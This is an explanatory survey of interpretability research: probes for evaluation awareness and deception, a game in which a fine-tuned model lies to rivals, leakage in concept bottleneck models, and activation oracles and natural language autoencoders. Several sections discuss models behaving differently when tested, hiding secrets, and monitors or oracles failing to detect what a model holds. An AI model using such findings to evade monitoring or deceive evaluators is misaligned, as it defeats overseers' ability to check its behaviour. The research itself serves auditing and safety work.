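Safety researchers want to know whether a model can tell that it is being tested, since it might behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Several studies have trained probes to detect this evaluation awareness. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) points out that test questions usually have a distinctive layout, such as a list of options from A to D, and that a probe may detect only the layout.

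Devbunova separated the two by building four groups of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and real user messages of matched length. For the third group, another language model rewrote user messages in benchmark layout. The fourth contained opening lines from a dialogue test, which look like ordinary conversation. A second probe trained on all four groups, so layout no longer predicted the label. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

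| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the layout almost perfectly. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic style while keeping their layout had almost no effect, so tone does not explain the result.

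The model itself may not have been wrong about these prompts. A user's question rewritten as multiple choice does look like a test, and nothing in the first line of a conversation shows that it came from a test. The error rates count how often the probe misjudged a prompt's origin, which the model may have had no way to know. The second probe's success has a similar weakness, because its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. It could have learned to recognise the dialogue dataset and the rewriting model's style.

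Ordinary controls can miss this kind of confusion. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with random directions and with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, but these comparisons would not rule out that the probes were detecting other aspects of layout. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controlled for layout better by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length. The pairs still differed in wording that mentioned a test or ordinary use, so the probe could have learned to detect those words.

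Deception probes may similarly be detecting false statements rather than an intention to deceive. *Position* (2026) ran published probes on honest responses that resembled deception, including sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and translations of a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. Detecting false statements is still useful in some settings.

### Truth or the expected answer

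A probe can also fail because two properties always coincide in its training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The true bit and the expected answer are therefore always the same with an ally and always different with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be tracking either one.

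Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time, then measured how well probes ranked the rival cases by the true bit. On this scale, 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards. A probe trained only on ally cases scored 0.006, while one trained on both ally and rival cases scored 1.000 on the same activations.

A score of 0.006 means that the probe separates the two cases almost perfectly but swaps them. If the expected answer is the label instead of the truth, the same probe scores 0.994. The low score alone therefore does not show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Training can also produce models in which activation monitors stop responding while the behaviour continues, so there can be more than one explanation when a monitor does not respond.

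Good accuracy on honest cases does not show which property a probe tracks. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B under the same instructions. Both were perfect on allies, but on rivals the probe refitted to those instructions scored 0.080, while the probe from a different version of the prompt scored 0.986. Refitting a probe for each condition can therefore make the model appear to have changed when it has not.

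The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not test how much of the improvement came from the extra data. The prompt also states the secret bit outright, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. The probe's perfect score shows that the truth was still decodable while the model lied, but not that the model used it in producing the lie.

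## Does a concept bottleneck pass on only the concepts it names?

A concept bottleneck usually passes on more than the concepts it names. The model computes its answer from the concept scores, so it certainly uses them, whereas it may not use a property found with a probe. But a score can also carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. Leakage can make a model seem to rely on a short list of concepts when it doesn't, and it can cause a person's correction to a score to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

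### Two steps and three ways to train them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model. They resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept and train each neuron to predict its concept. If g is the network up to that layer and f is the rest, then

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ),

where ĉ is the list of concept scores and ŷ is the answer. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

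- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts, and separately teaches f to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training teaches g first, then teaches f to predict the answer from g's scores.
- Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c), where L_Y is the error in the answer, L_C is the error in the concepts and λ sets the balance.

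The experiments used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The X-ray figures are typical (root mean square) errors in predicting a severity grade from 0 to 3.

| Training | X-ray grade error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
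| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (by probe) |

Decoupling is still possible in this design, even though the answer depends only on the readout. The numbers in the readout affect the answer, but they may not represent what their labels describe. Models trained jointly made far fewer mistakes about species than models trained with the other two methods, with almost the same concept accuracy, so some of the gain probably comes from leakage.

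### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common bird species using a single concept, "has wings". It gives 0.95 to every bird of species A and 0.75 to every bird of species B. Both scores count as "present", so the concept prediction is always correct. But f, which predicts the species from the score, can reach 100% accuracy by checking whether the score is above 0.85. Rounding both scores to 1 removes the leak, and accuracy falls to 50%, the most that a concept true of every bird can support. Written explanations carry a similar risk, since their wording can hold information that a reader would not notice.

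Joint training rewards this kind of leak. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. For the concept, this error is 0.05 for species A and 0.29 for species B, an average of 0.17. Guessing the species gives an error of ln 2, or 0.69, but a steep enough f can use the gap between the scores to bring the species error close to zero. The leak therefore lowers the total error whenever λ is below about 4, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds. A larger λ wouldn't rule out the leak, because the model could use scores of 0.99 and 0.98 instead.

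Sequential training removes the reward, since g is not trained on the answers, but the gap can arise anyway. If the wings of species B are harder to see, g will give them lower scores, and f will learn to use the difference. Independent training prevents this because f learns from the true concept labels, which are 1 for both species.

### Irrelevant concepts, accurate answers

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage under sequential training with an extreme case. The model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A bottleneck that passed on only those two concepts could do no better than 50%, but the model reached 69%.

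A concept score carries information about an input's position in the data because it depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four clusters of points centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters. The correct answers, from the lowest cluster to the highest, are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict them. But a network that scores the concept by applying a sigmoid to height gives the cluster centres scores of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and a classifier can learn which scores go with which answer. In the paper's experiment, accuracy was 85.6% with the raw scores and 49.5% with rounded ones.

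Rounding also discards useful uncertainty. In another of their datasets, the answer was 0 exactly when the concept was impossible to determine. Accuracy with rounded scores was only 51.9%. They then ran the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each result and took the average, which raised accuracy to 95.2%. On a version of the odd-or-even task with two digits missing, accuracy with this method stayed at 50.2%, so the method kept the useful uncertainty without letting the leaked information back in.

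Rounding each concept to yes or no may not stop extra information from getting through when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the digits than they expected. Ten such concepts allow 1,024 patterns, which is enough to sort images into informative groups.

Another experiment used an incomplete list of concepts. Three independent concepts determined the answer, which was "yes" if at least two were true, but the model had neurons for only two of them. The experiment measured AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. A model using only the true values of two concepts could reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because the answer is uncertain whenever the two disagree. The jointly trained model scored 0.999. Each of its two neurons also predicted the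 missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled third neuron to hold the missing concept didn't stop the leakage, because that neuron did not reliably learn it.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in the knee X-rays. They trained models with one concept at a time and compared them with a predictor that used the concept's true value.

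| Source of the concepts | Grade error with one concept | Grade error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

Predicting from the tenth concept's true value gave an error of 0.80, but a joint model with only that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as with all ten. The model's score for that concept must have contained much more information than the concept itself.

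### Looking at the wrong part of the bird

A concept score can also be correct on every test image but depend on the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues made attribution maps for individual bird concepts. The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and those for leg colour did not highlight the legs. This happened with both independent and joint training, so pressure to predict the species cannot be the only cause.

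Attribution maps are unreliable, so this would be weak evidence by itself, but the labels make the finding easy to believe. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A network can get that label right by recognising a crow from its head, even in a photograph that hides the wings, so high concept accuracy on such data does not show that the network can detect wings.

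### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure is surplus accuracy. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

Λ = max(A_model − A_best, 0),

where A_best is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. In the two-species example, Λ is 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points. They make an exception for models with an openly declared side channel, an extra path by which other information reaches the answer.

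A positive Λ is strong evidence of leakage, but a Λ of zero is only weak evidence against it, because mistakes about concepts can lower accuracy by more than leakage raises it. In the X-ray experiment, the joint model with all ten concepts was much less accurate than predictions from the true concept values, so it had no surplus accuracy, even though the one-concept models show how readily joint training causes leakage. Λ would also count the genuine uncertainty in Lockhart and colleagues' ambiguous dataset as leakage if the true concepts there predict the answer no better than the rounded ones.

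Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, look for leakage in the least relevant concepts first. They order the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. They then train one simple classifier on the first ℓ predicted concepts and another on the first ℓ true ones, and compare their F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. Averaging the positive gaps gives

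LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ_ℓ max(F1_pred(ℓ) − F1_true(ℓ), 0),

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 for the true concepts, so that the maximum is 1. Suppose there are three concepts, and F1 for the true ones goes 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 as they are added, while F1 for the predicted ones goes 0.8, 0.8, 0.9. The average gap is about 0.17, Z is 0.33 and LEAK is 0.5. The final scores are equal, so a comparison using all three concepts would have found nothing.

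Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage as information:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Leakage is how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the true concepts. In the two-species example, the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit. In practice, researchers estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts and scores together, then subtracting the second's average prediction loss from the first's.

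In tests on artificial data with 30 levels of planted leakage, the estimate generally fell as the leakage fell. It was most reliable when the classifiers used XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Each classifier's loss overstates the uncertainty by an unknown amount, so the difference between losses can be too high or too low. The estimate sometimes even came out negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. It is therefore better suited to comparing models than to certifying that a model has no leakage.

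### Concepts labelled by foundation models

Concept labels are expensive, so many developers now get them from vision-language models, large networks trained on images and text. Some designs use CLIP, which scores how well a phrase matches an image. Others use Grounding DINO, which detects objects that a phrase describes. Debole and colleagues tested the quality of these labels. They gave every method the same list of concepts so that only the labels and the training differed.

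Agreement with the existing labels varied widely. On the birds, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO marked as present were labelled present, and it found 90% of all the concepts labelled present. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, the figures were 18% and 64%. The researchers suspect that they were lower because artificial images are too unlike the models' training data.

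They then trained concept bottleneck models on these labels. The three tasks were to detect a red pill in Shapes3D, predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes in CelebA, and name a bird's species.

| Dataset | Source of concept labels | F1 for the answer | AUC for the concepts | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
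| CelebA | Dataset | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Dataset | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

With CLIP's labels, the models answered nearly as well as with the dataset's own labels, or better, although their concepts were far less accurate. AUC values as low as 0.25 are well below chance, which would mean that many scores are higher when the concept is absent than when it is present. This is odd enough that comparing rows is safer than relying on the values themselves.

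The bird results also show that a low LEAK score doesn't guarantee correct concept labels. The CLIP-labelled model scored 0.01 for leakage, yet its concepts clearly did not match their names. LEAK counts only what the concept scores reveal about the species beyond what the true concepts do, and true bird attributes already identify the species well, so there is little more to reveal.

Debole and colleagues note that larger vision-language models might label better than the ones they used. Better labels would make the names more accurate but would not remove leakage, since the CelebA model trained on human labels still had a leakage score of 0.41.

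### When a correction makes the answer worse

These models appeal to practitioners mainly because a person can correct them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur score and the model will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues found that replacing two concepts with their true values cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Leakage can reverse this benefit. In the two-species example, the model correctly classifies a bird as species B from its wing score of 0.75. A person confirms that the bird has wings and sets the score to 1. The model then predicts species A, because the correction, though accurate, erased the information it was using.

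The method of correction can make this worse. When f takes raw scores as input instead of probabilities, no score obviously means "certainly present", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the score in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". In the example, the 95th percentile is species A's score. Making f use probabilities improved the response to corrections on the real birds, but raised the error before any correction from 19.9% to 22.4%.

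Another X-ray model was trained with a λ of only 0.01, so it gave the concepts very little weight. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. The independently trained model had the lowest error of the three once all ten concepts were corrected, which makes sense because its f had learned from true concept labels.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the training objective is at fault because it requires each score to encode its concept but doesn't stop the score from encoding other information. A score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

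To remedy this, they add a penalty that pulls the score for a yes-or-no concept towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, discouraging any other variation. In the two-species example, the penalty would push the two birds' scores together. It also provides a definite value to use for corrections.

To measure the effect, they hid some factors from the concept list and trained classifiers to recover them. The table shows how much more of the uncertainty about those factors the scores removed than the true concepts did, with no penalty and with the strongest penalty. MPI3D is another set of images of simple objects, and AwA2 is a set of animal photographs.

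| Dataset | Hidden information, no penalty | With penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about it, so almost all of the original accuracy must have come from leakage. Results on the photographs were more mixed. The penalty barely reduced the hidden information in CIFAR-10, and there was little to remove in AwA2. On the birds, a network with no concept training at all also scored 3.8%, so naming the concepts had not restricted what the model passed on. These results support the claim that the standard design imposes no bottleneck, but the amount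 of leakage depends heavily on the task.

Correcting concepts had effects that followed the same pattern. Correcting many of them sometimes increased the error of standard models, while models with a weak or moderate penalty improved the most. On AwA2, where little had leaked, all the designs responded almost identically.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts that leakage happens but rejects the aim of eliminating it. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the list omits "scales", a strict bottleneck may never recognise reptiles reliably, and few people will use a model that is much less accurate than the alternative. Some information therefore has to bypass the named concepts, and the important question is whether it interferes with them.

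He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the unnamed part of the model's representation holds everything relevant to the answer that the concepts leave out. Localisation means that what each concept contributes to the answer sits in the part that a correction changes. To encourage both, he adds the error that the model makes after every concept has been replaced by its true value,

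L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with true concepts), y).

He tested this on the birds with only 22 concepts. In one model, f received 500 unlabelled numbers as well as the 22 concept scores. This model's accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra numbers, and its concepts were about equally accurate. It also benefited more from corrections. Several other leaky designs that had stopped responding to corrections improved when he added L_int.

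He compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species to check whether the leaky model used the concepts similarly to the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as two independent models shared with each other (4.5). Without L_int, only 2.0 matched. This shows that the named concepts had the largest individual weights, but 500 small weights can have a larger combined effect than five large ones. The unlabelled numbers, which no one can interpret, presumably provided most of the extra 26 points of accuracy.

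Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, it can't fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. That seems to confuse the right answer with the model's answer. If a model uses only the listed concepts, they fully account for its answer, even though they can't fully account for the right one. An auditor who needs to know everything behind a decision may prefer the model without leakage, even though it is less accurate. Someone who wants accurate answers and the ability to correct them has good reason to choose the leaky one, especially if the unlabelled part is declared instead of hidden inside a score called "has wings".

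### Correcting some concepts but not all

Espinosa Zarlenga is also one of the researchers who then found a gap in his definition. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still give worse answers after a correction. For any rate p of concept mistakes below one half, and any number n, they construct a case in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only

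−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

but correcting the concept raises the average squared error by at least np. With p = 0.01 the shortfall is about 0.08 bits, and n can be as large as we like.

In a simplified case, a model's answer is ĉ + z, where ĉ is its score for a concept and z is an unlabelled number. The right answer is 1. The concept is present, but the model scores it 0 and has learned to make up for the mistake by setting z to 1. Correcting ĉ to 1 without changing z gives an answer of 2. The harm in the theorem has no upper limit because squared error has none, so we can infer little from the theorem about how often a classifier would go wrong.

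L_int trains the model for the case where someone has corrected every concept, but a busy doctor would check only a few. Verghese and colleagues built 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and, for each list, trained models with additional unlabelled numbers. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded the average error after each step. They call an order harmful if the error rises above its starting level at any point.

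With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the error, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful at some point along the way. They added a second penalty, which applies whenever one more correction increases the error:

L_mono = average of max(error after − error before, 0).

This lowered the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, and accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%. Harm was also more common when the list of concepts left out more of what determined the species, which is when leakage is most useful.

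The 91.2% includes even tiny rises in error during a sequence of 50 corrections. The largest rise averaged only 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both penalties. But these are averages over many photographs, so there could still be a serious mistake on a particular one. A doctor would start with the concepts that looked wrong instead of choosing at random, so the rate of harm in practice could be higher or lower.

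## Do explanations in ordinary language describe the activations they are made from?

Explanations in ordinary language usually get the topic of an activation right, but many of their details are false, and the score used in training does not measure whether they describe what the activation does. Another language model, the describer, writes these explanations, so they can mention anything, whereas a concept bottleneck can report only on a fixed list of concepts. The describer also has its own knowledge, so a correct explanation may be a good guess based on little information from the activation.

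### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the underlying model. Each question is ordinary text with a placeholder token for every activation. At an early layer, they add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

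h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

The added term has the direction of v and the length of h, so activations from any layer enter at the same scale.

They trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and requests for the words just before or after the activation. The experimenters always knew the answer from the text.

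In the harder tests, the oracle had to report information that the text did not contain. One test used 20 models fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle had been trained on activations from the original model only. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and tend to answer even when confidence is low.

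### Reading or guessing?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether describers need the activations at all. They studied two older methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which activation oracles build on, fine-tunes the describer to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes involves no training and simply inserts an activation into a language model while it processes a prompt. The questions asked for simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. For comparison, the same language model received the text and the question but no activations. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact:

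| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Good results on these questions are therefore no evidence that a describer reveals anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the input text from the activations. For most kinds of fact, answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT, so a describer could succeed by recovering the text and using its own knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and reports that it explains many apparent successes of publicly released oracles.

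To find out whose knowledge the describer was using, Li and colleagues made up people with imaginary countries, foods and games, and taught these facts to some models but not others. Averaging their results over six attributes gives:

| Which model had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Only the describer | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Only the underlying model | 0.00 | 0.00 |

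The describer was just as accurate when the underlying model had never learned the facts, so the describer's correct answers must have come from its own knowledge or from luck. Luck probably played a part, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Lucky guesses were rarer in the experiment where only the underlying model had learned the facts, because that experiment used more values.

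A test of whether a describer's answers depend on the activations should keep the describer, the input text and the question the same, and change only the model that supplies the activations. One version of that model should have the information needed to answer the question, and the other should lack it. The answers will differ between the two versions if they depend on the activations, and will be much the same if the describer is guessing. Comparing a describer with a text-only baseline is a useful first check, but a describer can beat the baseline just because it was trained to answer briefly. Li and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as correct only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

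Despite the zeros, oracles do read some information that is absent from the text, though not reliably. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test in which the prompt contained only an imaginary person's name, and the oracle had never learned anything about that person. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. The Taboo result is also hard to explain as guessing, because the oracle had no other source for the secret words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced vague and invented answers.

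### An oracle that could not name one word

An oracle trained on the very model under investigation might be expected to read that model best. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words, and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. Every oracle started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so none of them inherited the habit of keeping a secret. These are the results for models that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the game:

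| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Gave the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

For models trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

The original model's oracle could name the word from the same activations, so the missing answers were not due to missing information. Bersia and Gaintseva also found that a probe inside the failing oracles could identify the secret word far more often than chance. This is weaker evidence, because a probe might identify each fine-tuned model from some other trace. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored the correct word's probability most, which suggests that these layers help suppress it.

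Which word an oracle missed depended on the model it was trained on. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. A likely reason is that every activation in an oracle's training carried a trace of the same word, but the correct answers were unrelated to that word, so training rewarded ignoring it. An auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model could likewise train it to ignore whatever is hidden in that model. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

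### From activation to text and back

Oracles need training questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the underlying model together. The describer turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation R(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the two,

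L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

after scaling every activation to length 1. The score is the fraction of variance explained, as for sparse dictionaries.

Plain copies of the model produced nonsense at first, because the describer had never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore began with supervised examples, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model might be "thinking" about at the end of each. The describer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

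In the next stage, the describer writes several explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the more successful ones more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same texts. The describer's reward is

−log(reconstruction error) − β D_KL(describer now ‖ describer after the supervised start).

D_KL measures how far the describer's word probabilities have moved since the supervised stage, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty helps keep the text readable, which reconstruction alone doesn't require. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs produced garbled text even though the score rose. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

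Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the text had become a code by paraphrasing it, reordering its points and translating it into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

That meaning is often wrong, however. The describer confabulates, or invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific source that the passage did not mention. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes, especially ones that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and treating the rest as hypotheses.

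Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less cautious and presented the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, and his interim report, *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, describes its outputs as mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

### Enough to identify an activation

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests the wrong property. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify it, not a correct description of what it does.

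Their example is an explanation that contains two claims. The first claim is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first may be enough to rebuild the activation. Suppose we replace the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score will change only as far as the new words change the reconstruction. If the error is 0.30 with the true claim and 0.29 with the false one, training favours the false one.

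An experiment with deliberately false summaries supports this. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the usual way and one whose supervised examples came from Claude with instructions to make every statement false. Another version of Claude then judged the claims in their explanations:

| Supervised examples | Final score | Claims judged true |
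|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Ordinary training also made the explanations less accurate than they were after the supervised stage, when 21% of claims were true. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last word scored 0.67. Claims about Opus 4.6 were much more accurate than those about Qwen2.5-7B, which is a small model. But the Opus NLA scored lower, at 0.61, so a higher score does not imply more accurate text.

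Training does remove some claims that add nothing to the reconstruction. In another version of the experiment, every supervised example ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within about the first 100 of 780 training steps, presumably because explanations have a length limit and a constant sentence wastes space. A false claim that varies with the activation is harder to remove, because it can help the reconstructor as much as a true one.

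Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims and found that deleting a true one usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld point out that these claims were all about the input text. The result doesn't show whether the same holds for claims about the model's reasoning.

### Editing the explanation

The developers' best reply is that they did not rely on the score. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The experimenters changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the reconstructions,

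Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text),

to the model's activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen strength. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to use "rabbit", because adding a "mouse" direction might make "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

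In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a direction that made odd answers more common than a random direction did. The edit didn't mention any number, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the experimenters could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

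Other findings had support from independent methods. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began. This led the developers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

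Šekrst and Geld accept these results but say the support comes from the experiments, not from reconstruction. That seems right, so the reply covers only claims that someone has tested. The results do show that explanations can be a good source of hypotheses, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them. Šekrst and Geld also propose a practical check. An auditor can edit one claim about the activation's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts, much as researchers swapped Texas for California in the Dallas example.

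The check is least conclusive for the claims that matter most to safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They read explanations at 50 random points in each transcript and found such signs in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The signs became less common when they made the prompts more realistic, and changed as expected when they strengthened or weakened a direction for evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's layout would change in the same ways. Devbunova's probes had this problem.

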